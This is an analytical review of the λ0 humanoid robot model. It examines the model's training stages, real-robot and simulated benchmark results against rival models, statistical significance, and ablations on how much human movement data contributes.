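Xu and colleagues write that the action expert has had plenty of practice producing hand movement by the start of Stage II. The team then freezes the output layer for hands, keeping its parameters fixed, and adds new layers for the whole body. The October paper lists only the backbone as training in Stage I, but its settings for that stage include a backbone learning rate that is a tenth of the general one.

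The papers also use opposite signs for flow matching, but this makes no practical difference. Xu and colleagues define the velocity as ε − a and lower the noise level from one to zero. In the earlier example, the velocity becomes −1.2 and each step changes the noise level by −0.1, so the number still rises by 0.12 per step.

Both papers report the same real-robot scores, the same 90.0% success rate in SIMPLE, and the same scores for a version of λ0 that skipped Stage I. That version's scores are hard to interpret because the papers differ on what Stage I trains. According to the September paper, skipping it removed the training on hands for both the backbone and the action expert, but according to the October paper, it did so only for the backbone.

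## How well λ0 performs, and how far the tests reach

After its robot training, λ0 attempted four tasks on a real G1 and completed 25 of 40 trials. The team ran the same trials with four other models, and the best, π0.5, completed 16. In simulation, λ0 completed 162 of 180 trials, but its lead was much smaller.

### Four tasks and their rules

A trial on the real robot counts as a success only if the right end state lasts for three seconds. A trial fails, for example, if the box slides off the table just after the robot lets go, or if the robot topples just after putting the bottle in the bin.

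| Task | What the robot does | What must hold for three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle disposal | Carries a bottle to a pedal bin, opens the lid with its foot and drops the bottle in | The bottle is fully inside and the robot stands unaided |
| Toy storage | Puts a toy into a box with one hand | The toy is inside, and the hand has let go without dragging it along |
| Parts-box transport | Carries a box of parts with both hands | The box is in the target area, both hands are off it and no parts have spilled |
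| Chair placement | Takes hold of a chair with both hands and pushes it under a table | The chair is within set limits for position and angle, and the robot has let go and is stable |

The team tested every model on the same ten starting arrangements for each task, in an order shuffled for each model, with the same instructions and time limits. The scorers did not know which model they were watching, which matters because they had to judge things like whether a grasp was "stable". The team does not say whether the people running the robot knew. All the objects had appeared in the robot demonstrations, so these trials do not test unfamiliar ones.

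Bottle disposal has the most steps that depend on the feet as well as the hands. The scorers looked for the following at each step, and the totals shown are for a robot that has completed every step up to that point.

| Step | What earns the points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The hand enters the area from which it can grasp the bottle | 10 |
| Grasp | The hold is stable; touching the bottle is not enough | 25 |
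| Lift | The bottle is clear of the table | 40 |
| Arrive | The robot stands where it can both press the pedal and drop the bottle | 55 |
| Press | The lid opens wide enough for the bottle | 75 |
| Release | The bottle goes into the bin | 95 |
| Stay stable | The robot stands unsupported for three seconds without hitting anything | 100 |

Each step counts separately, so a robot that loses the bottle on the way but still opens the lid gets the 20 points for the pedal.

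### The results

λ0 had the most successes on every task. The table gives successes out of ten, with average progress in brackets.

| Model | Bottle | Toy | Parts box | Chair | Total successes | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ0 | 5 (79.0) | 7 (81.0) | 7 (84.5) | 6 (77.0) | 25 of 40 | 80.4 |
| π0.5 | 2 (28.0) | 5 (64.5) | 5 (58.0) | 4 (65.5) | 16 of 40 | 54.0 |
| StarVLA | 0 (10.0) | 5 (55.0) | 3 (71.0) | 3 (82.5) | 11 of 40 | 54.6 |
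| Ψ0 | 1 (26.5) | 2 (30.0) | 1 (37.5) | 0 (33.0) | 4 of 40 | 31.8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0 (10.0) | 1 (19.0) | 0 (10.0) | 2 (46.0) | 3 of 40 | 21.3 |

StarVLA is a model built with an open, modular codebase of the same name. Ψ0 comes from the University of Southern California and GR00T N1.6 from NVIDIA.

The progress scores also give an idea of where the robots failed. If each successful trial earned the full 100 points, π0.5's two successes on the bottle task account for 200 of its 280 points, and its eight failures averaged exactly 10. StarVLA and GR00T N1.6 also averaged exactly 10. A robot gets 10 points for reaching towards the bottle but never holding it securely. By the same calculation, λ0's five failures averaged 58 points, slightly more than a robot earns by carrying the bottle to the bin.

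The largest gap in the table probably came from the grasp, before the robot had to walk or lift a foot. The bottle trials show that λ0 was much better at picking up this bottle with these hands, but they give little evidence about whether the rivals could have operated the pedal.

### Three successes against six, and a higher progress score

On the chair task, λ0 succeeded six times and StarVLA three times, yet StarVLA had the higher progress score, 82.5 against 77.0. The same subtraction explains this:

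StarVLA: (825 − 300) / 7 = 75 points per failed trial

λ0: (770 − 600) / 4 = 42.5 points per failed trial

The steps up to and including a steady push towards the table are worth 75 points, and getting the chair underneath is worth another 20. In StarVLA's failed trials, the robot seems to have pushed the chair all the way to the table but been unable to fit it underneath. λ0 finished more often, but its failures typically came earlier, around when the robot took hold of the chair or started to push.

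Xu and colleagues recommend reporting both measures for this reason. The runner-up also depends on the measure. The team's headline margins are 22.5 points over π0.5 on success and 25.8 points over StarVLA on progress, where StarVLA is second by a fraction of a point.

### Could the 22.5-point lead be luck?

With only 40 trials per model, the measured success rates are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson method, a standard one for small samples, gives λ0 an interval of 47–76%, which overlaps π0.5's 26–55%. The intervals for StarVLA (16–43%), Ψ0 (4–23%) and GR00T N1.6 (3–20%) all lie below λ0's.

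The overlap between λ0 and π0.5 does not settle the matter, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is real. A direct test asks how often a gap this large would appear if the two models were equally good. Together they succeeded in 41 of 80 trials, or 51.25%, so the usual formula gives

z = (0.625 − 0.400) / √(0.5125 × 0.4875 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 2.01

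A z of 2.01 corresponds to a p-value of 0.044, meaning that two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The formula is an approximation. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives 0.073, so the lead is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only by the first test. A 95% interval for the lead runs from about 1 to 42 points.

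A matched-pairs test would be better, since every model began from the same ten arrangements. If λ0 succeeded from every start where π0.5 did, and from nine others, that test would give a p-value of 0.004. If their successes overlapped as little as the totals allow, the p-value would be about 0.16. The team recorded a video and a log of each trial, so it could settle this by publishing the result for each starting arrangement.

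These calculations account only for chance variation between trials. Training the same model again from a different random start can produce a better or worse policy, and the reported scores do not average over several training runs. More trials from the same ten arrangements would narrow the interval but would not show how well λ0 performs in another room.

λ0 is probably better than π0.5 on these tasks, though the size of the lead is very uncertain. Its advantage over the other three models is too large to put down to luck in the trials.

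### How the team adapted the rival models

The models compared with λ0 all had to be adapted to control this robot. The team gave each one λ0's format for states and actions, then trained it to produce motion tokens for SONIC and commands for the Revo2 hands.

This was a considerable change for Ψ0. Wei, Jing and colleagues (2026) introduced the model in *Ψ0* and built it for another controller, AMO. Its actions consist of 36 numbers: joint angles for the arms and hands, the lean of the trunk, the height of the body, and the speed and direction of walking. Each hand has seven joints. The λ0 team kept Ψ0's backbone fixed and trained only its action expert, which is also how Ψ0's developers adapt it to a task. But the action expert had learned to output joint angles, and now had to produce a code in which no single number represents a particular joint.

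π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 started from their official pretrained parameters. The team replaced GR00T's final action layers wherever their size did not fit. StarVLA used Qwen3-VL-4B, a backbone about twice the size of λ0's, and its action expert began from random values unless the user supplied trained ones.

λ0 had already practised with SONIC's tokens for 100,000 updates on HumanVerse before it saw a robot demonstration. This is a legitimate advantage, since it is the point of the method. It does mean that the trials compare complete training recipes, and a rival may have lost because its earlier training suited a different kind of command. A version of λ0 without either stage of human data succeeded in only 15% of trials, fewer than π0.5, so λ0's architecture alone does not explain the lead.

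The team leaves out several details that could affect the comparison. It reports 50,000 training steps for StarVLA, the same as λ0's last stage, but gives no figure for the other three models. It does not say outright that every model learned from the same robot demonstrations, although the set-up suggests it. It mentions real-time chunking only for λ0 and Ψ0. If the others ran without it, they may have paused or jerked between chunks, which would be a serious handicap for a robot that has to balance.

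Another group's tests show how much results depend on the set-up. In *Being-M0.7*, Yue, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three of the same rival models to control a G1 through SONIC, using different hands and a different camera. The robot had to walk to a table and pick up a doll, find a hidden doll by its reflection in a mirror, or scoop a toy fish out of a tank with a net.

| Model | λ0 team's trials | Trials by Yue and colleagues |
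|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 3 of 40 | 13 of 15 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 7 of 15 |
| Ψ0 | 4 of 40 | 3 of 15 |

GR00T N1.6 went from last place to tied for first with the group's own model. The tasks were different and probably easier, but that cannot explain the change in ranking. The cause may be the λ0 team's version of GR00T, but different hands or demonstrations could have the same effect. GR00T's 7.5% is a result for one particular adaptation, not a measure of what the model can do.

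Two of the models compared with λ0 also had newer versions. Physical Intelligence had described π0.6 in 2025, and *CHAMP* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, lists GR00T N1.7 alongside N1.6. *CHAMP*'s own experiments still use N1.6, π0.5 and the original Ψ0, so the λ0 team's choice of models was normal for the time. But beating these versions doesn't show that λ0 would beat the best models Physical Intelligence or NVIDIA had in October 2026.

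### The simulated tests

*SIMPLE* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) offers many more trials and a common set of rules. It simulates a G1 in 50 indoor scenes, with 60 tasks and more than 1,000 objects. The program MuJoCo calculates the physics, and a second program, Isaac Sim, draws realistic pictures for the robot's camera.

Wei and colleagues' main comparison uses six tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easiest level varies the background and adds distracting objects. The next changes materials and lighting, and the hardest also changes where the robot and the target objects start. Each model attempts each task ten times at each level, for a total of 180 trials.

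λ0 completed 162 of them, or 90.0%. StarVLA completed 155 and Ψ0 154. The next model, ACT, completed 149, although it is a small network that Wei and colleagues included as a classic baseline. They attribute its strong showing to the simulated demonstrations, which are cleaner than real ones. The table gives successes out of 30.

| Task | λ0 | StarVLA | Ψ0 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend and pick up | 30 | 23 | 30 | 28 |
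| Hand over | 29 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Grasp at a table | 27 | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| Move and pick up | 28 | 28 | 26 | 25 |
| Carry between tables | 23 | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Move, bend and pick up | 25 | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| Total | 162 | 155 | 154 | 149 |

λ0 leads StarVLA by 86 to 75 on the first three tasks, which need little or no walking, but trails it by 76 to 80 on the other three. This is a slightly awkward result for a model whose special feature is coordinated walking and handling. At the hardest level, λ0 leads StarVLA by only one trial, with 52 successes out of 60 against 51.

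A difference of seven or eight trials in 180 could easily be due to chance. The test used above gives a p-value of about 0.25 for λ0 against StarVLA and 0.20 against Ψ0, and even the lead over ACT is statistically borderline.

SIMPLE also tests less of λ0 than the real-robot experiments do. In the benchmark's standard format, the model outputs targets for the arms, hands and trunk, along with a few walking commands, and a separate controller moves the legs. The λ0 team kept this format, so the model did not produce SONIC's motion tokens. What λ0 learned from HumanVerse about stepping and shifting weight could help only indirectly.

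Wei and colleagues report that model rankings in the SIMPLE simulator closely match those from earlier tests on real robots. Ψ0's developers reported those tests when they introduced the model, and Songlin Wei led both that project and SIMPLE. In the λ0 team's results, the simulated and real rankings differ. Ψ0 completed 154 of 180 simulated trials and 4 of 40 real ones, whereas π0.5 completed 92 in simulation and 16 on the robot. The real trials used different tasks, hands and commands, so this does not prove the simulator wrong, but it suggests that a high score in SIMPLE is a poor guide to how well a model will perform after it is adapted to another controller.

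### The best configuration for each task

The 90.0% is based on the best configuration on record for each of the six tasks, as the team discloses in the appendix to *λ0*. The configurations may differ in which saved version of the model they use and in how it generates actions, so the team warns against reading the results as a comparison at fixed settings. The team also could not establish that it had chosen these configurations on separate validation trials. In September, Xu and colleagues had presented the same 90.0% as a straightforward lead.

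Choosing the best result after the fact inflates a score even if all the configurations are equally good. Suppose λ0 had two configurations that both succeed 86% of the time, about the rate of StarVLA. In 30 trials, each would average 25.8 successes, with a typical variation (standard deviation) of

√(30 × 0.86 × 0.14) ≈ 1.9

The better of two such results is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean:

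25.8 + 0.56 × 1.9 ≈ 26.9 successes, or just under 90%

Choosing the higher score from two identical configurations for each task would therefore produce almost the whole lead. The team has not published how many configurations it tried, so the actual inflation could be smaller or larger. It describes no such selection for StarVLA, which it also tested itself. The other rivals' scores come from SIMPLE's public leaderboard and match those Wei and colleagues reported after adapting and testing the models themselves.

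*Z-sight* (2026), a study from November, used a stricter protocol to compare models on twelve SIMPLE tasks. It used the same saved version of each model for every task and ran all the trials three times, for a total of 1,080 trials per model.

λ0 also trained on one SIMPLE task at a time. This is normal for the benchmark, since Wei and colleagues did the same with the models they tested. But it means that the 90.0% belongs to a set of specialists. Yue and colleagues instead trained one version of each model on all six tasks together. Ψ0 then completed 116 trials, compared with its 154 on the leaderboard, and GR00T N1.6 fell from 88 to 61. π0.5 hardly changed, going from 92 to 95. Some of the difference may come from how the two groups trained the models, but two of the three did much worse as generalists. *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* (2026) also reports scores for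 a single model on the same six tasks. There is no such score for λ0.

### SIMPLE since September

The λ0 team took its rivals' scores from the leaderboard as it stood on 13 September 2026. It is unclear which model leads now or whether λ0 has an official entry. Newer studies do not give a clear ranking either, because they test different subsets of the 60 tasks.

Han and colleagues report a score of 84.8% for their model, CHAMP, on seven tasks that include opening an oven and pushing an office chair. That is lower than λ0's 90.0%, but their tasks were evidently harder for all models, since CHAMP's best rival, GR00T N1.6, reached 61.9%. Only bending to pick something up seems to appear in both sets of tasks. Ψ0 succeeded in all 30 leaderboard trials of that task, but in 16 of 30 when Han and colleagues trained it. That difference of 14 trials on one task is twice λ0's total lead over StarVLA.

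*Kimodo-Policy* (2026) covers eight tasks and, like the λ0 team, takes competing models' scores from earlier publications instead of retraining those models. Its developers point out that the comparison is not uniform, and claim only a small numerical advantage.

Taken together, these results place λ0 among the strongest models on the original six tasks. They do not show that it is the best.

### Has anyone repeated the tests?

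No independent run of λ0 is known. Two research groups discussed the model in November. Han and colleagues describe its training but leave it out of their SIMPLE comparison. *EgoLoAF* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also describes λ0, but compares its own method with a policy trained by teleoperation. Other groups probably haven't run λ0 because they lack access to the trained weights and the robot demonstrations.

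Like λ0, CHAMP drives a G1 through SONIC and combines a Qwen backbone with an action expert. Its developers trained it on about 2,298 hours of human, robot and simulated movement. They report a 91.4% success rate on seven real-world tasks, which cannot be compared with λ0's 62.5% because each group chose its own tasks. Ψ0's developers reported a lead of at least 40 points over the next-best model, GR00T N1.6, in their own laboratory. In all three cases, the developers' own model won on tasks they had selected and against rivals they had adapted. This could happen without bad faith, since a team knows its own model best, but it is a good reason to wait for independent trials.

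### Is λ0 a foundation model?

Some of the evidence supports calling λ0 a foundation model, a base that developers can adapt to many uses. The team used the same pretraining for two quite different sets of commands, one for the real G1 and one for SIMPLE, and for ten tasks in total. The team also uses the term no more loosely than its competitors do. Ψ0's developers put "foundation model" in their title based on eight real-world tasks with a single type of robot, and they trained Ψ0 further on 80 demonstrations of each task.

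That figure of 80 is useful because a base's value depends partly on how little it takes to build on it. The λ0 team has not published the corresponding number, or said whether a single trained policy handled all four real-world tasks or each had its own.

The tests are also narrow in other ways. The simulated robot is a G1 too, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried full-sized humanoids. In every trial that counts towards the 62.5%, λ0 had trained on robot demonstrations of the task. With objects that appeared only in human demonstrations, average progress was 55.8%.

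Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *LocoManiLab*. They trained twelve policies, all using SONIC, on lists of 50 simulated household tasks, then tested them on tasks and rooms not in the training data, where success rates dropped sharply. In a separate comparison of two policies with five controllers, the choice of controller could change which policy performed better. Neither λ0 paper includes a test on tasks without any demonstrations, or on the real robot with a controller other than SONIC.

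λ0 can fairly be called a foundation model in the sense that it is pretrained and a laboratory with a G1 can train it further for its own tasks. The term can also mean a model that can take on new tasks or new robots with little extra work, but the team has not yet tested whether λ0 can do this.

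## How much of the result comes from human data

λ0's lead on the real robot could come from its human recordings, its architecture or simply its longer training. To find out, the team trained versions of λ0 on less human data, or none, and gave them the same four tasks. The results are fairly clear that human data helped. They are less clear about what larger amounts would add, or how far the benefit extends to objects the robot has never handled.

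### Leaving out a stage

The team ran an ablation, a test that leaves out part of a system to measure how much worse the rest performs. They trained one version without Stage I (public videos of hands), one without Stage II (HumanVerse), and one without either. Every version had the same architecture, started from the same Qwen model and finished with Stage III on the same robot demonstrations. The success rates and average progress below come from *λ0*, the October paper. The last column is a calculation that assumes every successful trial earned the full 100 points.

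| Human data | Successes | Success rate | Average progress | Average progress in failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages I and II | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 80.4 | 48 |
| Stage II only | 20 of 40 | 50.0% | 75.9 | 52 |
| Stage I only | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 59.9 | 48 |
| None | 6 of 40 | 15.0% | 54.0 | 46 |

HumanVerse made a much larger difference than Stage I. It raised the number of successes from 9 to 25 in the versions with Stage I, and from 6 to 20 in those without. If HumanVerse had no effect, a gap as large as either of these would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

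The evidence for Stage I is much weaker. Stage I added five successes when used with HumanVerse and three without it, but the combined p-value is about 0.16, so the hand videos may have contributed little to these four tasks.

On average, failed trials earned about half the available points in every version. In the toy and parts-box tasks, a robot with 45 points has a stable grasp but has not yet lifted the object. HumanVerse seems to have made failures rarer without changing how far the robot typically got before failing, though the averages could combine very early and very late failures.

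When trained without human data, λ0 made the same average progress as π0.5 but completed fewer trials, so the full model's lead does not come from the architecture alone.

### What changes along with the data

The team concludes that whole-body training contributes more than hand data. This is true of the two stages as λ0 used them, but the stages differ in more than which part of the body they cover. Based on the October paper's description, a version without Stage II would have started robot training with an action expert that had never produced a movement. Some of HumanVerse's benefit may therefore come from early training on SONIC's motion tokens.

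The team could isolate the value of whole-body movement by training on the same HumanVerse videos twice, once with movement data for the whole body and once for the hands alone. In *EgoScale*, NVIDIA researchers Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for fingers, pretraining a model on human videos with either wrist movement alone or wrist and finger movement together. The wrist-only version did poorly on all their tasks, and its robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. The missing finger data is the most likely reason, since both versions learned from the same kind of video.

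If whole-body recordings teach coordination, HumanVerse should help more with the bottle task, which needs a foot on the pedal, than with putting a toy in a box with one hand. Readers can't check this because the team gives only averages over the four tasks for the reduced versions.

The benefit also depends on the number of robot demonstrations, which is unpublished. A model with very few of them has more to gain from human data, so the 47.5-point difference between the full model and the version without human data may be larger or smaller in another laboratory.

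### The simulated results and three odd percentages

Human data helped less in the SIMPLE simulator, where even the version without it did well. The table gives success rates at the benchmark's three levels of difficulty.

| Human data | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages I and II | 90.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Stage II only | 88.0% | 91.7% | 83.7% | 87.8% |
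| Stage I only | 83.6% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| None | 83.3% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 79.4% |

Three of these figures, 83.6%, 83.7% and 88.0%, are not possible with 60 trials at each level. Fifty successes give 83.3%, 51 give 85.0%, 52 give 86.7% and 53 give 88.3%. Xu and colleagues printed the same figures in September, and neither paper explains them. All three are within half a point of a possible score, and changing them to the nearest one would not alter the order of the four versions.

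The full model completed 162 of 180 trials, and the version without human data completed 143. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But the team scored the full model using the best configuration for each task, and it has not verified that it chose configurations the same way for the reduced versions. If it did not, that could account for part of the gap.

The simulated gain still suggests that λ0 learned something general from people, such as how a hand approaches an object, and not only how to use SONIC's tokens. SIMPLE doesn't use those tokens, so training on HumanVerse should not have helped there if λ0 had learned nothing else from it.

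### Progress with more of HumanVerse

The team next varied the amount of human data in Stage II, from none of HumanVerse to all of it, while keeping Stage I, the model size and the robot demonstrations the same. The hours in this table are approximate. They exclude recordings the team held back for testing but include any it later found unusable.

| Share of HumanVerse | Hours | Average progress | Gain per doubling since the row above |
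|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 59.9 | |
| 5% | 24 | 64.2 | |
| 10% | 48 | 67.3 | 3.1 |
| 25% | 120 | 72.1 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 240 | 76.4 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 480 | 80.4 | 4.0 |

Going from 5% to 100% means doubling the data a little more than four times, so the average gain per doubling is

(80.4 − 64.2) / log₂(100/5) = 16.2 / 4.32 ≈ 3.7 points

The gain from each doubling of the data shows no sign of shrinking, but each doubling needs twice as many new recordings as the last. The first 24 hours added 4.3 points and the last 240 hours added 4.0, so an hour of recording added about ten times as much at the start as at the end. The trend must eventually flatten because progress cannot exceed 100.

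Every version trained on HumanVerse data received 100,000 updates in Stage II, so these figures help separate the effect of the data from that of extra training. The version trained on 5% of the recordings scored only 4.3 points higher than the version that skipped the stage, while the version trained on the full dataset scored 20.5 points higher. Practice with the robot's commands therefore seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. The comparison is imperfect, because long training on a small dataset can also hurt performance.

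The individual steps are too small to trust on their own. Each score is an average over 40 trials, with many at 100 points and others below 50. For the full model, the average has a standard error of at least 4 points, which is as large as most of the steps. The five scores from 5% to 100% still lie within about half a point of a straight line when plotted against the number of doublings. Using the same starting arrangements for every version would remove some of the scatter, but a repeat of the experiment would probably fit a line less closely. The overall rise of 20.5 points is much less likely to be due to chance.

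The team reports success rates only without HumanVerse (22.5%) and with all of it (62.5%). It is unclear whether the success rate also rises steadily with more of the data, or whether most of the improvement comes at one point.

### Predicting unfamiliar recordings

Robot trials are slow, so the team also measured how well each version predicted human movement in recordings it had not trained on. The model receives a picture, an instruction and a body state from one of these recordings and predicts the movement that follows. Its average error is called the validation loss. A lower loss means better predictions, but the test does not run the model on a robot.

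The team set aside whole recording sessions for testing, so that λ0 could not do well by memorizing a kitchen from a training episode filmed on the same visit. There are two test sets, each drawn from 44 sessions. The "representative" set has 513 episodes that reflect the mix of recordings in HumanVerse, and the "clean" set has 1,008 episodes from sessions with few gaps in the body and hand tracking.

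The team trained the model on five amounts of data and took the lowest loss each one reached. From 5% to 100% of the data, the loss fell by 35.5% on the representative set and 40.6% on the clean one. The team then fitted a curve to the five values:

L = a + b ln D

Here L is the loss, D is the percentage of HumanVerse used in training, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. Because ln(2D) is always ln D + ln 2, each doubling changes the loss by the same amount, b ln 2. For the representative set, b is about −0.0013, so

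−0.0013 × 0.693 ≈ −0.0009

The clean set gives nearly the same reduction per doubling, 0.000877. R², a measure of fit in which 1 is perfect, is 0.987 for the representative set and 0.990 for the clean one. These values are less impressive than they look, because a curve with two adjustable constants usually passes close to five steadily falling points.

The best moment to stop training depended on the amount of data, as the results for the representative set show.

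| Share of HumanVerse | Updates at lowest loss | Loss at the end, compared with the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 | 24.7% higher |
| 10% | 12,000 | 19.0% higher |
| 25% | About 22,000 | About 6.5% higher |
| 50% | 37,000 | At most 1.4% higher |
| 100% | 99,000 | At most 1.4% higher |

The rise in loss after its lowest point is a sign of overfitting. With 24 hours of recordings, the model trains on the same episodes repeatedly. At first it learns patterns that also hold elsewhere, such as bending before reaching for a low shelf. Later it can reduce its training error only by memorizing details, perhaps that one person always turns left after opening a certain cupboard. Memorizing these details makes its predictions worse for other people and rooms.

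The loss was lowest after roughly 700 to 1,200 updates for each 1% of the dataset, as one would expect if repeating an episode helps up to a point and then does harm. With the full dataset, the lowest loss came 1,000 updates before training ended, so longer training might have reduced it further.

Overfitting also complicates the robot results. The team says it used the same rule to choose a saved version of the model for every amount of data, but does not say what the rule was. If it always chose the final version, the models trained on little data would have been badly overfitted when they were tested on the robot, and adding data would appear to help more than it would for a laboratory that stops training early.

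### What five training runs can show

Each amount of data had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The team says its fits describe the measured range and do not support predictions beyond it. It also tested only one model size, and a larger model may benefit more from the same recordings. The comparisons planned in *Movens-Zero* (2026), a study of another humanoid model that learns from human videos, vary both the amount of data and the size of the action expert.

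The experiment also doesn't show what data from a new city or a new group of people would add, because of how the team chose the smaller sets. Each set is part of the next larger one, and the team spread its choices across activities and recording sessions. If the spread was even, the 5% set already has about two episodes of each of HumanVerse's 827 task types, so adding data mostly means adding more episodes of the same activities from the same sessions.

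This matters because the variety of the data may be more valuable than the amount. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier robot research in which adding new environments and objects kept improving a policy, while adding more demonstrations soon stopped helping. Chinese robotics specialists made a similar point in 虎嗅网's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a panel discussion about the industry's talk of a million hours of data. Peng Pai, co-founder of the robotics company 酷哇科技, said that driving 100 kilometres along a nearly empty road might teach a model almost nothing, whereas a single plastic bag at a busy market junction could reveal a disagreement between the vehicle's sensors.

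### From 500 hours to 100,000

Zheng and colleagues provide the best evidence on much larger amounts of human data. They trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of egocentric video with estimated wrist and finger movements, then trained each one further on robot demonstrations. The robot, a Galaxea R1 Pro with two arms and 22-joint hands, rolled up a shirt, separated a playing card from a deck, moved fruit with tongs, unscrewed a bottle cap and used a syringe. Its base and trunk stayed fixed during these tasks.

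Average task completion, a score that includes partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human data to 0.71 with 20,000. This is a gain of about 9.5 percentage points per doubling of the data, more than twice λ0's, although the tasks and scoring are too different for a direct comparison. The researchers trained each version twice from different random starts and used 100 robot demonstrations per task, or 20 for the shirt task.

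They found the same type of curve for validation loss:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

They define D as the number of hours. But the formula then gives a negative loss above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. It gives sensible values if D stands for thousands of hours. The loss is then 0.024 at 1,000 hours, and at 20,000 hours it is

0.024 − 0.003 × ln 20 ≈ 0.015

On that reading, 20 times as much data reduced the loss by about 37%. λ0's loss fell by 35.5% when its data also grew 20-fold, from 24 hours to 480. The two models predict different movements, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the pattern is not specific to HumanVerse.

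Zheng and colleagues also report that validation loss strongly predicts robot performance, based on comparisons of models trained on different amounts of data. If more data improves both measures, they will correlate even if lower loss does not itself improve performance. A stricter test would compare models that had the same amount of data but different losses.

None of this research involved learning to walk. *WholeBodyWAM* (2026) is a closer match to λ0 because it pretrained a humanoid model on whole-body movement. It compared no pretraining with pretraining on about 1,000, 2,000 and more than 4,000 hours of data. As the data grew, errors in predicting whole-body movement fell on three tasks, and scores on a real robot rose. This supports the λ0 team's finding with a different model and a dataset several times larger.

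The largest claim comes from the Chinese company Light Origins. According to 吴 (2026), in *从海量互联网视频中学习人类动作 亮源新创发布全身智能基础模型Light-O1*, Jiang Xu, formerly of OpenAI, founded it in late 2024. 凤凰网科技's *亮源新创发布全身智能基础模型Light-O1* (2026) reports the company's account of its model Light-O1, which learned from internet videos of people before training on data from a particular robot. The company increased the human data to 100,000 "action hours", about 200 times the length of HumanVerse. It says that errors in predicting the robot's actions followed a power law:

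L = c · D^(−α)

The λ0 team's formula reduces the loss by the same amount with each doubling of the data, while a power law reduces it by the same percentage. The difference is hard to see over a short range. The published figures imply a loss of about 0.011 with 24 hours of data and 0.0071 with 480, and both types of curve can pass through those two values.

| Hours | Same amount per doubling | Same percentage per doubling |
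|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.0110 | 0.0110 |
| 120 | 0.0089 | 0.0087 |
| 480 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 120,000 | About 0 | 0.0031 |

At 120 hours, the two curves differ by about 2%, which is too little to tell them apart with one training run. At 120,000 hours, one predicts that the model makes no errors and the other that it still makes almost half as many as now. The first prediction is clearly wrong, because people do the same task in different ways and no model can predict every choice. The second could be wrong too, so the λ0 team was right not to extend its curve.

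Light Origins measured its results offline and in open loop, meaning that the model predicted movements for recorded scenes and its mistakes did not affect what it saw next. On a real robot, if the hand drifts to the left, the next picture shows it in the wrong place, and small errors can build up. The company also showed its LightBot robot handing over a towel, putting slippers away and picking up rubbish, but these demonstrations do not show whether the robot would have done worse with less human data.

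| Study | Amounts of human data | Prediction error | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ0* | None to about 480 hours | Fell 35.5% from 24 to 480 hours | Progress rose from 59.9 to 80.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Fell | Completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| *WholeBodyWAM* | None to over 4,000 hours | Fell | Scores rose |
| Light-O1 | Up to 100,000 hours | Fell | No comparison reported |

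The hours in each row measure different kinds of data. HumanVerse includes body movement recorded by trackers, while software has to estimate the movement in Light-O1's internet videos. Xiaomi also pretrained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of recordings made without a robot, but people made these with hand-held grippers. Because of these differences, the models can't be placed on one curve to predict what λ0 could do with 100,000 hours. The studies agree only that more human data helps. It improved predictions in every study, and robot performance wherever researchers compared it.

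### Objects that only people had handled

The main trials used objects from the robot demonstrations. In a separate experiment, the team tested whether human recordings can prepare λ0 for other objects. The robot demonstrations used one set of objects, A, while a second set, B, appeared only in demonstrations by people. The robot had to do the same four tasks with unfamiliar objects, such as a different bottle or chair.

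One version of λ0 trained on robot demonstrations with the A objects and human demonstrations with both the A and B objects. Another trained on the robot demonstrations alone. The table shows how these two versions and π0.5, the best of the competing models, did with the B objects. Each score is an average over 40 trials.

| Model | Human demonstrations | Robot demonstrations | Progress with B |
|---|---|---|---|
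| λ0 with human data | A and B | A | 55.8 |
| λ0 without human data | None | A | 48.4 |
| π0.5 with human data | A and B | A | 46.5 |

Human data raised λ0's progress by 7.4 points, with improvement on all four tasks. If the human data made no difference, all four would still improve by chance about one time in 16. A gain of 7.4 points is also not large for averages over 40 trials. The result is promising but needs repeating. The team gives no success rates for these trials, so it is unclear how often the robot finished a task with a new object.

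The gain is much smaller than in the main trials, where human data raised progress from 54.0 to 80.4. The team ran the two experiments separately, and the version for new objects had extra human demonstrations, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, training on human data seems to have helped λ0 far more with familiar objects than with new ones. This is a little disappointing, because the human demonstrations included these exact new objects.

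The experiment cannot show which human data produced the gain. The version with human data was trained on the Stage I hand videos, HumanVerse, and demonstrations of people handling A and B, while the other version was trained on none of these. The demonstrations with B may have taught λ0 how to grasp the new bottle. Or λ0 may have already learned from HumanVerse how to grasp bottles in general, in which case the demonstrations with B added nothing. The October paper acknowledges that its comparison does not separate these possibilities.

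Training another version of λ0 on all the human data except the demonstrations with B would help show whether those demonstrations are necessary. If that version scored about 56 with the new objects, a laboratory could rely on general recordings. If it scored about 48, someone would have to record people with every new object, which is still easier than teleoperation but much less convenient than using general recordings.

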